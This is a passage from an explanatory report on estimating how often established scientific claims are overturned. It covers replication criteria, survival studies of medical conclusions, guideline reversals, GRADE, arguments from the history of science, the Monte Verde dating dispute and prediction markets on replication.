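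(197 × 0.255 + 547 × 0.100) / 744 = 0.141

This corresponds to a correlation of 0.14, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.21, so the replication succeeds again.

A small change in the replication result can also change a verdict. If the replication had found a correlation of 0.08 instead of 0.10, its p-value would have been 0.06 and it would have failed on significance, though the other two verdicts would be the same. The meta-analysis criterion is so lenient that even a correlation of 0.01 would have passed, because the combined result depends mostly on the original study. Part of the outcome is therefore known in advance. *Evaluating meta-analysis as a replication success measure* describes how researchers calculated the probability of success under this criterion for 17 SCORE studies before they saw the replication results.

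The criteria test different things. Pooling makes sense if the original result is unbiased and the aim is to combine all the evidence, but published results are often biased upwards. The interval criteria test whether the original estimate was accurate, so they also count a replication as a failure when its effect is much *larger* than the original. The psychologist Daniël Lakens (2026) argues that replicators should revisit the original question, not pose a new statistical one. On that view, statistical significance is the natural criterion for SCORE, because the teams designed their studies around it.

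Even with the question settled, one replication may be too little to answer it. In *Evaluation of replication success*, van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026) tested the thirteen methods under conditions like those in SCORE. At typical sample sizes, none was reliable for judging whether a replication had succeeded. They then pooled each original with its replication, using methods that correct for bias in the original. Depending on the method, they could reject "no effect" in 59.2% to 81.3% of pairs, though the estimated effects were much closer to the replication's than to the original's. Many claims that failed to replicate by the significance criterion may therefore be partly right.

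The choice of criterion also affects a forecaster's score. Someone who gives every paper a 49% chance of replicating gets a Brier score of 0.25 under the significance criterion, the best possible for a constant forecast. Under the meta-analysis criterion, the same forecasts score about 0.26, while 75% for every paper would score about 0.19. Forecasters' rankings can also change, because the criteria often disagree about which papers failed (the median correlation between two criteria's verdicts was 0.51). Forecasting questions about replication should therefore specify the criterion. Significance is a reasonable default because it applies to every study and nearly always matched the replicators' judgement (a correlation of 0.98).

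### Other sources of labels

SCORE followed several smaller projects. In the early 2010s, the psychologist Brian Nosek and colleagues repeated 100 psychology studies and matched the original result 39% of the time, according to The New York Times (2026). That figure was the replicators' own judgement. The project's report, *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), gave 36% when success meant a statistically significant replication, 68% when it meant a significant effect in the pooled original and replication data, and 47% when it meant that the replication's confidence interval contained the original effect. This last criterion produced SCORE's lowest rate, probably because SCORE's replications were larger. A larger study has a narrower interval, which is more likely to exclude the original effect.

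Camerer and colleagues repeated 18 laboratory experiments in economics in 2016, and 11 gave a significant effect in the same direction as the original. In cancer biology, a team including Nosek repeated 50 experiments on animals and human cells, and fewer than half of the results held up, according to The New York Times.

Individual researchers also publish replications, which are scattered across journals and online archives. The Framework for Open and Reproducible Research Training (FORRT), a network of researchers and volunteers, gathers them in two databases. The older one, the FORRT Replication Database, includes statistical results such as effect sizes. Its successor, the FORRT Library of Reproduction and Replication Attempts (FLoRA), leaves these out to grow faster and cover every field. In 2026 FLoRA held over 2,100 pairs of original and repeat studies, with another 1,000 awaiting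 checks, according to *Did you know this study was replicated?* by Weinerova, Wallrich and Röseler. Software that includes a language model finds candidate studies and extracts their outcomes. Two people then check each entry, and a project leader settles any disagreement.

The labels in FLoRA are less uniform than SCORE's because each replication's authors decide whether it was "successful", "failed" or "mixed", and their criteria vary. The sample is also far from random. Researchers often repeat a study because its result is famous or doubtful, and FLoRA includes only studies presented as replications. FORRT's *Explore replication and reproduction evidence* warns that the database is neither representative nor comprehensive. A model can learn from the entries which features are associated with failure, but their overall failure rate is a poor starting probability for findings outside the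 database. Most findings have no label. Röseler, Wallrich and Azevedo (2026), in *Keeping track of replications and reproductions with the FORRT Replication Database*, say that replicability is unknown for over 95% of psychological research.

The Center for Open Science's *Replicability Project* on health behaviour is a newer source, and its subject is closer to medicine. It is repeating studies published between 2015 and 2024. As in SCORE, the organisers fix the claim and peers review the plan before each replication begins. Teams had to report by 1 December 2026, and the Center plans to release all the outcomes this month. Early results are available in the Center's *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, where 46% of the first 41 completed replications succeeded.

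Teams in this project need enough data for a 90% chance of detecting the target effect. If they base their sample size on the published effect and the true effect is half as large, the chance of detecting it falls to about 37%. A failed replication in this project may therefore be weaker evidence against a claim than one in SCORE, where the typical replication had more power.

### From one finding to a consensus

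All these labels describe single findings. FORRT cautions that one failed replication does not show that the original finding is false, since chance, low power or a change of setting can also cause a failure. How much a failure should lower belief in a consensus claim depends on the other evidence for it and whether the supporting studies could all be wrong for the same reason.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that a claim starts with a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. Published studies support a true claim 80% of the time. They support a false one 20% of the time, because researchers have some freedom in analysing data and journals prefer positive results. Each supporting study therefore multiplies the odds by 4. The replication is stricter. A true claim still passes 80% of the time, but a false one passes only 5% of the time. A failure is then 20% likely if the claim is true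 and 95% likely if it is false, so it multiplies the odds by 0.20 / 0.95, or about 0.21.

With one supporting study, the odds are 1 to 1, a probability of 50%. The failed replication cuts that to 17%.

With ten independent supporting studies, the odds that the claim is true are ¼ × 4¹⁰, or about 262,000 to 1. A failed replication reduces them to about 55,000 to 1. This barely changes the probability that the claim is true, and a reasonable person would suspect that something went wrong with the replication.

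But the ten studies may not be independent. Suppose that, if the claim is false, there is a 10% chance that all ten share a flaw that produces positive results as often as a true effect would. The ten studies together now multiply the odds by

0.8¹⁰ / (0.1 × 0.8¹⁰ + 0.9 × 0.2¹⁰) ≈ 10

Ten studies with the same possible flaw are then weaker evidence than two independent ones, which would multiply the odds by 16. Even a hundred such studies would multiply the odds by only 10.

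| Evidence for the claim | Belief before | After one failed replication |
|---|---|---|
| One study | 50% | 17% |
| Ten independent studies | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| Ten studies, 1% chance of a shared flaw | 96% | 84% |
| Ten studies, 10% chance of a shared flaw | 71% | 34% |

The last two rows assume that the replication avoids the flaw. If it has the same flaw, as another observational study of hormones would have had, its result is almost no evidence about the claim, because a false claim would pass as often as a true one. A large randomised trial avoided that flaw and also provided stronger evidence. If a true claim would pass a test 99% of the time, a failure would reduce the 71% in the last row to about 3%.

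The numbers are invented, but two conclusions do not depend on them. First, a failed replication may do little to weaken a consensus that rests on truly independent studies, so a forecaster who applies SCORE's failure rate to such claims will be much too pessimistic. Second, once there are several studies, the chance that they share a flaw matters far more than how many there are.

Whole literatures have failed in this way, including the one on ego depletion, the idea that using self-control on one task leaves less of it for the next. Psychologists had published scores of supportive experiments before 23 laboratories ran the same preregistered test in 2016. An automated reanalysis of their data, The Stochastic Parrot's *Ego depletion, tested by 23 labs that all pre-registered to publish* (2026), puts the average effect at 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06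 to 0.11. Defenders of the idea objected to the task the laboratories used. In 2021 one of them, Kathleen Vohs, led a test in 36 laboratories with different tasks, and the effect was again close to zero.

Another test case is the search for "candidate genes", which researchers picked in advance because their biology suggested a link to a disorder. Hundreds of papers connected such genes to depression, mostly using small samples. In 2019 Border and colleagues examined 18 of the most studied candidate genes in samples of up to 443,264 people. As a group, these genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes.

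Selective publication can make a false effect look well established even if no single study contains a major error. If an effect does not exist and 5% of studies find it by chance, 200 studies will yield about ten positive results. If only those ten are published, readers will see unanimous support for the effect.

This affects whether skill at judging single findings carries over to consensus claims. In both of these literatures, the shared weakness was visible in individual papers, which had small samples and many possible ways to analyse the data. A forecaster who learned from replication labels to distrust such papers would have been right to doubt the consensus too. The hormone studies had a different weakness, which new studies of the same kind shared. Under SCORE's rules, such findings could be labelled "successful", and a forecaster trained on those labels would learn to trust them.

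## Setting a starting probability for an established claim

A forecaster can estimate the probability that a consensus claim will be overturned by starting with the base rate for comparable claims and adjusting for the specifics of the claim. The estimate depends heavily on which claims count as comparable, how long the forecast runs and what counts as overturned.

### Choosing the comparison group first

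Every claim belongs to many groups. In 1996, the claim that hormones protect the heart could be grouped with claims about preventive medicine, with claims about established practices facing a large trial, or with causal claims based on observational studies. Failure rates for groups like these range from 9% for trials relevant to family doctors to 5 out of 6 for highly cited non-randomised studies, if weakened results count as failures. People who doubted the hormones and people who prescribed them could each have picked a group that supported their view.

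Choosing in advance removes much of that freedom. After reading only the claim and the name of its field, the forecaster can write down the type of claim, the event that counts as failure, the deadline and the study that will supply the rate. The forecaster then adjusts for details such as the size of the best trial.

The rate also has to match what is being forecast. Reversal rates from medical journals apply only to practices that somebody has tested in a trial. Survival studies follow a set of claims over many years, whether or not anyone tests them, and count how many are still accepted. They therefore provide the whole fragility estimate, which is the chance of a decisive test multiplied by the chance of failing it.

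### How long conclusions about liver disease lasted

In *Truth Survival in Clinical Research*, Poynard, Munteanu and colleagues (2002) examined 474 conclusions about cirrhosis and hepatitis published between 1945 and 1999. They selected articles from each five-year period, mostly from the *Lancet* and *Gastroenterology*, and copied the sentence in each abstract that best summed up the findings. Six liver specialists read these sentences without knowing the date, journal, authors or method, and marked each as still true, obsolete or false.

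In 2000 the specialists judged 285 conclusions (60%) true, 91 (19%) obsolete and 98 (21%) false. The half-life, the time it takes for half of the conclusions to fail, was 45 years. This counts obsolete conclusions as failures, though many were probably replaced by something better without being shown wrong. Only the 98 false conclusions, about half of the 189 failures, clearly count as overturned.

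"True" here means that specialists still believed the conclusion. A similar panel in 1996 might well have judged the claim about hormones and the heart true. Each conclusion came from a single article, and some were never a consensus.

Surprisingly, only 57% of conclusions from meta-analyses, which pool the results of several studies, still held after 20 years, compared with 87% of those from non-randomised studies and 85% of those from randomised trials. The way the team dated failures may explain much of this gap. They treated every failed conclusion as having lasted until 2000, even if doctors had dropped it long before. A conclusion from 1950 that was refuted in 1960 would therefore be recorded as lasting 50 years. Most of the meta-analyses were recent, and a failed conclusion from 1985 would be recorded as lasting only 15 years.

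After critics objected to this dating, the team estimated the year of each failure. The update, *Hirsch Index and Truth Survival in Clinical Research* (Poynard, Thabut and colleagues, 2010), found no significant difference in survival between the three designs. The first author's h-index, a measure of publications and citations, also did not predict survival in the main analysis.

Whether a conclusion was positive or negative did matter in both versions. In the update, 72% of negative conclusions, such as that a treatment does not work, survived for 50 years, compared with 40% of positive ones. Part of the reason is that negative conclusions rarely become obsolete. The specialists labeled 2% of them obsolete, compared with 25% of positive ones. A forecaster should still give a claim of no effect a lower starting probability of being overturned, but the difference should be smaller than these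 figures suggest if only outright failure counts.

### From a half-life to a probability

To turn a half-life into a probability for a particular deadline, forecasters can use the *hazard*, written λ, which is the rate at which claims that are still standing fall. If the hazard is constant, the probability that a claim falls within T years is

P(T) = 1 − exp(−λT)

For a half-life of 45 years, λ is ln 2 / 45, or about 0.0154, so roughly 1.5% of the surviving claims fall each year. Over ten years,

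P(10) = 1 − exp(−0.154) ≈ 14%

The probability that a claim fails within 20 years is 27%, slightly less than double the ten-year probability, because a claim can fail only once. If about half of the failures are overturnings, the probability that a claim is overturned within ten years is about 7%.

But the hazard is unlikely to be constant. Poynard and colleagues reported in the update that 85% of conclusions survived for 20 years and 52% for 40. Those figures imply a hazard of about 0.8% a year in the first two decades and 2.5% a year in the next two. At these rates, a new conclusion would have an 8% chance of failing in the next ten years, and one that had already lasted 20 years would have a 22% chance.

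The later hazard may reflect the medicine of the 1940s to 1960s rather than a tendency for claims to weaken with age, because only conclusions published before 1970 could reach the age of 40 by 2009. The published figures are also not fully consistent. They put survival at 85% for all conclusions at 20 years, but at 87% or more for every study design at 25 years, which is impossible if the designs together make up the whole sample.

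A mixture of strong and weak claims has the opposite effect, lowering the group's hazard over time. Suppose that 20% of the claims in a group are weak, with a constant hazard of 10% a year, and 80% are strong, with a constant hazard of 0.2% a year. About 14% of the group will be overturned in the first decade, just as with a 45-year half-life. Most of those will be weak claims, so a larger share of the survivors will be strong. As a result, only about 7% of the survivors will be overturned in the second decade, and about 4% of the remainder in the third.

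Tests also aren't spread evenly over time. The claim about hormones stood for years and then was overturned within weeks of one trial's report. When a large trial is due before the deadline, a survival rate is the wrong starting point, because it averages over claims that nobody was about to test. The forecaster should instead multiply the chance that the trial reports in time by the chance that an established practice fails. If those chances are 90% and 24%, the starting probability is 22%.

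The liver study also offers a rare test of whether a half-life works as a forecast. If conclusions failed at a constant rate, about 37 of the 285 judged true in 2000 should have failed by 2009. The specialists reclassified only three of them as false or obsolete, and restored two other conclusions to true. The method probably discouraged changes, since the panel started from the earlier verdicts and changed one only if at least three of its five members agreed. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that 14% is too high for claims that specialists still accept.

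### Other definitions of failure

The definition of failure can affect the starting probability far more than the shape of the hazard does. In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, Shojania and colleagues (2007) followed 100 systematic reviews of drugs, devices and procedures, published from 1995 to 2005 and based on randomised or nearly randomised trials. They looked for signals that a review needed updating. One kind of signal was a change in statistical significance, or a relative change of at least 50% in effect size, for a main outcome or for deaths. Another was new information that would matter to doctors, such as a harm or an important caveat.

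A signal appeared for 57 of the 100 reviews, and the median time without one was 5.5 years. Seven reviews already had a signal on the day they were published. The constant-hazard formula fits the early years fairly well. It predicts signals for 22% of reviews within two years, and the team found 23%. Extended to ten years, it predicts 72%.

The 72% rate suits a question about whether the best current estimate will change noticeably. It is not the chance that a well-reviewed treatment will turn out not to work, because many signals refined or narrowed a conclusion that still held. Signals came sooner for reviews on heart disease (hazard ratio 2.70) and for reviews whose trials had disagreed with one another (2.15).

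Guideline recommendations are closer to consensus claims, because a committee of specialists has told other doctors to rely on them. Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) tracked 619 recommendations from 11 guidelines that the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association published between 1998 and 2007. All were "class I", meaning that doctors should use the treatment or procedure. In the next versions, published between 2006 and 2013, the committees kept 495 (80.0%), downgraded or reversed 57 (9.2%) and left out 67 (10.8%).

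The 9.2% is an upper limit on outright reversals in that group, since a committee that softens "should" to "may" has not declared the treatment useless. The omitted recommendations are harder to interpret, because a committee might drop one that is wrong, one for which a better treatment exists, or one that has become too obvious to state.

Converting these shares into ten-year figures requires the time between versions. The AHA/ACC's *Guideline on the Management of Patients With Lower Extremity Peripheral Artery Disease* (2016) says the two societies generally publish full revisions every five years, but the publication dates in this sample suggest a gap closer to seven. The table below uses both intervals and assumes a constant hazard.

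| Source | Claims | What counts as failure | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poynard and colleagues | conclusions of single articles on liver disease | false or obsolete | 14% |
| The same | the same | false only | 7% |
| Neuman and colleagues | strong recommendations in cardiology | downgraded or reversed | 13–18% |
| Shojania and colleagues | systematic reviews of treatments | a signal for updating | 72% |

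If no particular trial is in view, 5–10% seems a reasonable starting probability that later evidence will overturn an established medical claim in the next ten years. The 14% also includes conclusions that became obsolete, and the cardiology range also includes recommendations that were only softened.

### Adjusting for the strength of the evidence

In the cardiology study, committees also kept recommendations more often when the evidence was stronger. Where the level of evidence was known, they kept 90.5% of the recommendations that rested on several randomised trials, 81.0% of those that rested on one trial or on observational data, and 73.7% of those that rested on expert opinion. They downgraded or reversed only 3.8% of the best-supported group, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Those percentages imply 4 recommendations out of 105. Of the other 514, they downgraded or reversed 53, or about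 10%.

After adjusting for differences between guidelines, Neuman and colleagues found that the odds of being downgraded, reversed or omitted were 3.14 times higher for recommendations based on opinion than for those based on several trials, and 3.49 times higher for those based on one trial or observational data. The confidence intervals are wide, so these estimates do not show which of the two weaker kinds of evidence is worse. A recommendation based on opinion may also last only because nobody tests it.

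Guidelines can contain many recommendations that lack strong evidence. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology and American Heart Association guidelines*, a review of guidelines from 2013 to 2024, found that only 3–9% of recommendations in some areas, including heart rhythm disorders and valve disease, had the top level of evidence.

It is tempting to go on narrowing the comparison group until it closely resembles the claim, but small groups give erratic rates. In one of the 11 guidelines, the committee kept only 15.4% of the recommendations, which looks alarming until one works out that this is 2 out of 13. A common remedy is to pull the rate for a small group towards the rate for the larger one:

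adjusted rate = (failures + m × overall rate) / (claims + m)

Here *m* is the number of imaginary claims that fail at the overall rate. It should be large if similar groups usually have similar rates. Setting *m* to 20 lowers the estimated share of recommendations not kept in the small guideline from 85% to 45%. The same correction raises the 3.8% for recommendations with several trials only to 4.7%, because that group is much larger.

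Many claims have no group like these, but they may have a *GRADE* rating. GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a system for rating confidence in a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies usually start at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five problems: flaws in the studies, disagreement between them, patients or outcomes that differ from the ones in question, imprecise results, and signs that unfavourable results went unpublished. They can also raise the rating of observational evidence, for example when the effect is very large. *Clinical practice recommendations on the management of perioperative cardiac arrest* is one of many guidelines that use GRADE.

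A high GRADE rating is partly a forecast. Evans, Gartlehner and colleagues explain in *The predictive validity of GRADE for the stability of effect estimates* that it means raters are confident that an estimate is close to the true effect and will therefore stay stable as new studies appear.

Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans (2015), in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, tested that forecast on 50 bodies of evidence that Cochrane reviewers had rated high, each with more than eight randomised trials. They put the trials in order of publication and cut each sequence short, perhaps after the first four or six trials, to show how the evidence had looked at the time. This produced 160 partial summaries. Thirteen professional reviewers rated them, two to each summary, without seeing the final result. An early estimate counted as stable if its statistical significance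 matched the final one and the size of the effect was similar. The team tried three definitions of "similar".

In an earlier survey, 208 producers and users of systematic reviews expected at least 86% of high-rated estimates to stay stable. Gartlehner and colleagues found that 71% or 76% did, depending on the definition. The respondents expected no more than 33% of the lowest-rated estimates to stay stable, but 54% did under the strictest definition. The ratings had a C index (the same measure as AUC) between 0.56 and 0.58, barely better than guessing.

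These results are weaker evidence against GRADE than they seem. Only 17 of the 160 summaries received a high rating. Of those 17 estimates, 12 were stable, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 47% to 87% and just includes the expected 86%. Every sequence also came from evidence that ended with a high rating. Topics where early results collapsed, or where good trials never followed, had little chance of being included, which probably made the low ratings look too pessimistic. However, the final estimates included the early trials, which made all the early estimates look more stable.

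The test also included only evidence from randomised trials, so it could not show whether observational studies deserve the lower rating that GRADE gives them. That rule may be GRADE's most useful feature for consensus claims. It would have given a cautious rating to the claim that hormones protect the heart, however many observational studies supported it.

For evidence from trials, both studies suggest a modest adjustment. The odds of an unstable estimate were about twice as high for the lowest GRADE rating as for the highest, and the odds of losing a cardiology recommendation were about three times as high with weaker evidence. If the odds differ by a factor of three between weak and strong evidence, the odds for a claim at either end differ from those for an average claim by a factor of about 1.7. A starting probability of 7% has odds of 0.075. Multiplying those odds by 1.7 gives a probability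 of about 11% for a claim with weak evidence, and dividing them by 1.7 gives about 4% for one with strong evidence.

The adjustment should be larger for a causal claim that rests only on observational studies and will soon be tested in a large trial, because the few such claims among the highly cited papers Ioannidis followed held up poorly.

### Theories that no trial can settle

Scientists can't test a theory like plate tectonics in a randomised trial, and no survival study has measured how long theories last before they are overturned. Philosophers have instead argued about what the history of science implies for the theories scientists accept now.

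In 1981, the philosopher Larry Laudan listed twelve theories and supposed entities that had seemed successful before scientists abandoned them. They included phlogiston, a substance supposedly released by burning, and caloric, a fluid supposed to be heat. The *pessimistic induction* generalises from such cases: most successful theories of the past turned out to be false, so most present ones probably will too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* traces the argument to a dispute in Paris in the 1890s, when Leo Tolstoy and others expected later generations to regard some of the science of the day as people then regarded medieval scholasticism.

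Laudan's list contains only failures, so it can't provide a failure rate, just as a catalogue of medical reversals can't if it leaves out upheld practices. Mizrahi, in *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, notes that some philosophers read the argument instead as a set of counterexamples to the idea that a successful theory must be roughly true. A few good cases are enough for that purpose.

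Even someone who expects most accepted theories to be overturned eventually should assign a fairly low probability to any one of them being overturned in the ten years to 2036. If 80% of accepted theories are overturned within 150 years, the chance at a constant hazard rate is about 10% per decade. If half are overturned in that time, it is about 5%.

The pessimist also has to say what it means for a theory to be overturned. In the nineteenth century, Augustin Fresnel derived laws for how light reflects at a surface, and physicists understood them as describing vibrations in an invisible medium, the ether. Physicists later abandoned the ether, but the same equations follow from James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. The mathematician Henri Poincaré argued in 1900 that such relations are what survives when theories change. A forecaster should therefore give one probability that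 a theory's equations will survive and another that its physical explanation will.

Kyle Stanford's *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) gives a different reason for doubt. Scientists often accept a theory because it explains the evidence better than every rival they can think of, but this works only if they have thought of the true theory. Stanford uses nineteenth-century theories of heredity to argue that leading biologists repeatedly missed alternatives that fit the evidence of the time equally well and were later accepted. Scientists today may be missing alternatives too.

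More evidence of the same kind will not expose an alternative that nobody has thought of, just as it will not expose a flaw shared by every study. The argument is most worrying for theories about things far from direct observation that scientists reached by ruling out rivals. It applies less to claims they can check in many independent ways, such as that a particular virus causes a disease. Like the list of dead theories, the argument can't be used to estimate how often established claims are overturned. It is a reason to avoid probabilities very close to zero, but for a claim to be overturned in this way, somebody would have to think of the better theory, find evidence for it and persuade other specialists before the deadline.

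Mizrahi replied to the pessimists with a random sample. He searched three Oxford reference works on chemistry, physics and the history of science for the words "theory", "entity" and "posit", and randomly chose 40 of the 1,046 entries he found. He classed 32 as accepted, 5 as debated and 3 as abandoned (the ether, absolute space and epigenesis).

A random draw is better than a list of famous failures, but dictionaries of chemistry and physics mainly describe current science, so they are less likely to include ideas that scientists dropped long ago. Some of the labels are also doubtful. "Jumping genes" are among the debated entries, though Barbara McClintock won a Nobel Prize in 1983 for discovering them. Epigenesis, the idea that an embryo's parts form gradually, survives in broad outline in modern biology. Taken at face value, 3 out of 40 is 7.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about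 3% to 20%. Mizrahi also searched journal articles from 1982 onwards and found dozens of current ideas, more than the twelve on Laudan's list, but comparing the lengths of two lists does not give a failure rate either. A better method would be to sample claims from textbooks published in, say, 1900 and check how many were later overturned.

*How the Growth of Science Ended Theory Change* (Fahrbach, 2009) uses the exponential growth of research to challenge the idea that past centuries are a fair guide to the present. According to figures that Mizrahi quotes from Fahrbach's later work, scientists did half of all the research in history in the last 15 to 20 years. They abandoned every theory on Laudan's list more than a century ago, when they had done only about 5% of today's total. Today's best theories have therefore survived far more testing than phlogiston did.

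But research was also growing quickly in 1900, and physicists then could have used the same argument to defend the ether. To answer this objection, Fahrbach needs to show that recent testing differs in kind or has passed some threshold. Today's theories must also survive future research, and if research keeps doubling every 15 to 20 years, scientists will do as much in the next doubling period as in all of history so far.

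In *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022), Peter Vickers proposes two conditions for identifying claims that will last. At least 95% of the relevant specialists would state the claim as a fact without hedging, and those specialists form a large, international and diverse community. Diversity matters because people with different training and methods are less likely to share a blind spot. The claim about hormones would probably have failed the first condition, since even the Task Force that reported the large benefit in 1996 hedged its advice.

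These criteria are hard to check against history because there are no surveys of what, for example, chemists believed in 1780. If a historian found *n* past claims that met both conditions and none had been overturned, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be about 3/*n*. It would take about 300 such claims to justify a figure below 1%.

| Argument | What it implies for the next ten years |
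|---|---|
| Laudan's list | 5–10%, if 50–80% of theories fall within 150 years |
| Unconceived alternatives | no figure, but a reason to stay clear of zero |
| Mizrahi's sample | about 0.5%, if the 7.5% is spread over 150 years; probably too low |
| Growth of science | less than the historical rate, by an unknown amount |
| Vickers's criteria | below 1% for claims that meet them, if the criteria work |

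A 1–3% chance of being overturned within ten years is a defensible starting estimate for a theory that nearly all specialists accept and that several independent kinds of evidence support. An estimate of 5–10% is more prudent for a theory that rests mainly on ruling out known rival explanations. Both ranges are judgements, and the historical evidence is too thin to make them more precise.

### Monte Verde and the resolution date

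The answer to a forecasting question can depend a lot on the question's closing date, as a recent dispute in archaeology shows. Monte Verde is an ancient campsite in southern Chile, discovered in the 1970s. Its excavators dated it to about 14,500 years ago, more than 1,500 years before the Clovis culture of North America, which archaeologists had regarded as the first in the Americas. Testing announced in 1997 supported the early date, and the site became one of the main reasons to believe that people had arrived before Clovis.

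On 19 March 2026, Surovell, Méndez and colleagues reported the first independent investigation of the site in nearly 50 years, in *A mid-Holocene age for Monte Verde challenges the timeline of human colonization*. They concluded that the site is between 8,200 and 4,200 years old. They identified a layer of volcanic ash about 11,000 years old in deposits along the creek and argued that it lies beneath the level of the campsite. They also argued that the older dates came from Ice Age wood that the stream had washed out and dropped near the artefacts. Larson (2026), in *When did humans arrive in the Americas?*, reported that several outside experts found the argument convincing.

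In *Three Critiques* (2026), a set of letters posted at *Science* by early May, critics argued that the sampled layers do not match those of the campsite and that the chemistry of the ash does not fit the known eruption. Tom Dillehay, who led the original work, also rejected the new date in a detailed rebuttal. At the end of August, *Researchers defend older age of key archaeological site in Chile* (Dunham, 2026) reported that two groups had defended the older age in the journal *PaleoAmerica*. Dillehay said that no investigator at the site had seen such an ash layer since 1977, but Surovell stood by the results.

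Suppose someone had asked in 2015 whether archaeologists would overturn the accepted age of Monte Verde. With a deadline of 31 December 2025, the answer is no, because no independent team had yet published a check. With a deadline three months later, the answer is yes if one independent study in a leading journal is enough, but probably still no if most specialists have to reject the old age. The dispute has continued since. A forecaster who gave 5% would receive a Brier penalty of 0.0025 if the answer was no and 0.9025 if it was yes.

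For most of its history, the site also had a misleadingly good survival record, because no independent team had checked it. A forecaster who slightly lowered the probability of the claim being overturned after each year without a challenge would have reached their lowest estimate just before the challenge came.

The question needs a deadline and a rule for disputed claims. One option is to count a claim that is disputed at the deadline as standing, then judge it again five years later and record both answers. Even a long delay may not settle this case, because excavation destroys the deposits and, as Surovell told Larson, nobody can dig exactly the same place again.

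The claim that people reached the Americas before Clovis needs its own starting probability. Monte Verde did much to establish it, but other evidence has accumulated since, including footprints at White Sands in New Mexico that may be 21,000 to 23,000 years old. If the younger date for Monte Verde holds, the site will no longer be evidence for the claim, but the claim could still be true.

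## Human forecasters as the baseline

A base rate gives every claim in a group the same chance of being overturned, but people who read the papers behind a claim can also notice a small sample or a weak method. An automated forecaster is worth having only if it predicts better than people do, or about as well for much less money. Most measurements of human forecasting skill are based on single findings rather than consensus claims.

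### Surveys, markets and structured groups

The simplest method is a survey. Each participant reads about the original study and the planned replication, then estimates the probability that the replication will succeed, and the organisers average the answers. Averaging cancels errors that people make independently, but it also produces forecasts that are too close to 50%. Suppose three people start at 50%, and each finds a different, independent reason for doubt that brings them down to 30%. Combined, the reasons justify a forecast of about 7%, but the average is still 30%.

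A prediction market lets people with strong reasons for their view influence the forecast more. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) describes the design that most replication projects have used. Participants receive tokens and trade contracts that pay one token if a finding replicates and nothing if it doesn't. The organisers later exchange participants' winnings for money.

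With only a few dozen traders, a buyer may not find a seller. The organisers therefore use an automated market maker, a program that is always willing to trade. It sets prices by the *logarithmic market scoring rule*, which Robin Hanson devised. If traders have bought *y* contracts on success and *n* contracts on failure, the price of a success contract is

p = exp(y/b) / (exp(y/b) + exp(n/b))

The organisers choose the constant *b*. The larger it is, the more money it takes to move the price. A trader who buys success contracts until the price rises from p₀ to p₁ pays

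cost = b × ln[(1 − p₀) / (1 − p₁)]

and receives this many contracts:

contracts = b × ln[p₁(1 − p₀) / (p₀(1 − p₁))]

For example, suppose *b* is 100, the price is 0.50, and a trader believes the finding has a 70% chance of replicating. The trader can stop buying at any price.

| Price when the trader stops | Contracts bought | Cost in tokens | Profit if it replicates | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
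| 0.60 | 40.5 | 22.3 | 18.2 | 6.1 |
| **0.70** | 84.7 | 51.1 | 33.6 | **8.2** |
| 0.80 | 138.6 | 91.6 | 47.0 | 5.4 |

Traders maximise their expected profit by trading until the price equals their own probability, so the rule rewards honest forecasts much as the Brier score does. In practice, traders who are short of tokens or dislike risk stop earlier. On a market that opens at 0.50, the organisers can lose at most b × ln 2, or 69 tokens here.

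The third method is structured group discussion. The repliCATS project at the University of Melbourne was one of the two SCORE teams that collected human forecasts. It used the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci et al., 2025) describes how groups of four to six people used it.

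Each member first reads the claim, its main statistics and as much of the paper as they want. They then privately give the lowest plausible probability that the claim will replicate, the highest, and a best estimate, in that order, and write down their reasons. Asking for the two limits first makes people think about arguments on both sides. The members then see one another's numbers and reasons under assumed names and discuss them in an online chat. Each person privately gives a second set of estimates, with no obligation to agree, and the organisers combine these into one forecast.

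There are many ways to combine them. The project's dataset, *repliCATS-SCORE*, covers 4,000 claims and includes the results of 38 different aggregation methods.

### The first markets on replication

In *Could Gambling Save Science?* (1995), Hanson proposed betting on scientific questions. He argued that academic institutions reward researchers more for being popular than for being right, and that a betting market would reward those who reached the right answer before their colleagues did.

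The first large test on replications came twenty years later, when Dreber and colleagues (2015) ran prediction markets on 44 of the psychology studies that Nosek's project was repeating, in two batches in 2012 and 2014. Dreber and some of the same colleagues later helped run markets on three more replication projects, one in economics, one in psychology (Many Labs 2), and one on social-science experiments published in *Science* and *Nature*. Gordon and colleagues pooled the data from all four projects, which included over 15,000 trades and survey answers. They counted a forecast as right if it gave at least a 50% chance of replicating to a finding that replicated, or less than 50% to one that failed.

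| Project | Findings | Replicated | Markets right | Surveys right | Same answer every time, at best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 40 | 15 | 28 | 23 | 25 |
| Economics | 18 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Many Labs 2 | 24 | 11 | 18 | 16 | 13 |
| *Science* and *Nature* | 21 | 13 | 18 | 18 | 13 |
| **All four** | **103** | **50** | **75 (73%)** | **68 (66%)** | **53 (51%)** |

The last column shows how many findings a person would have predicted correctly by giving them all the same answer, whichever turned out to be right more often. In the first psychology project, the survey did worse than always predicting failure. In economics, neither the survey nor the market beat always predicting success. In the pooled data, the markets predicted more findings correctly than the surveys, but the difference was not statistically significant, though the markets' probabilities were significantly closer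 to the outcomes.

Both methods were too optimistic. The average market price was 63% and the average survey forecast 61%, but only 49% of the findings replicated. The published averages, spreads and correlations imply Brier scores of about 0.19 for the markets and 0.21 for the surveys, compared with 0.25 from always forecasting the base rate. Subtracting 14 percentage points from every price would have improved the markets' score to about 0.17, but nobody knew the right correction in advance.

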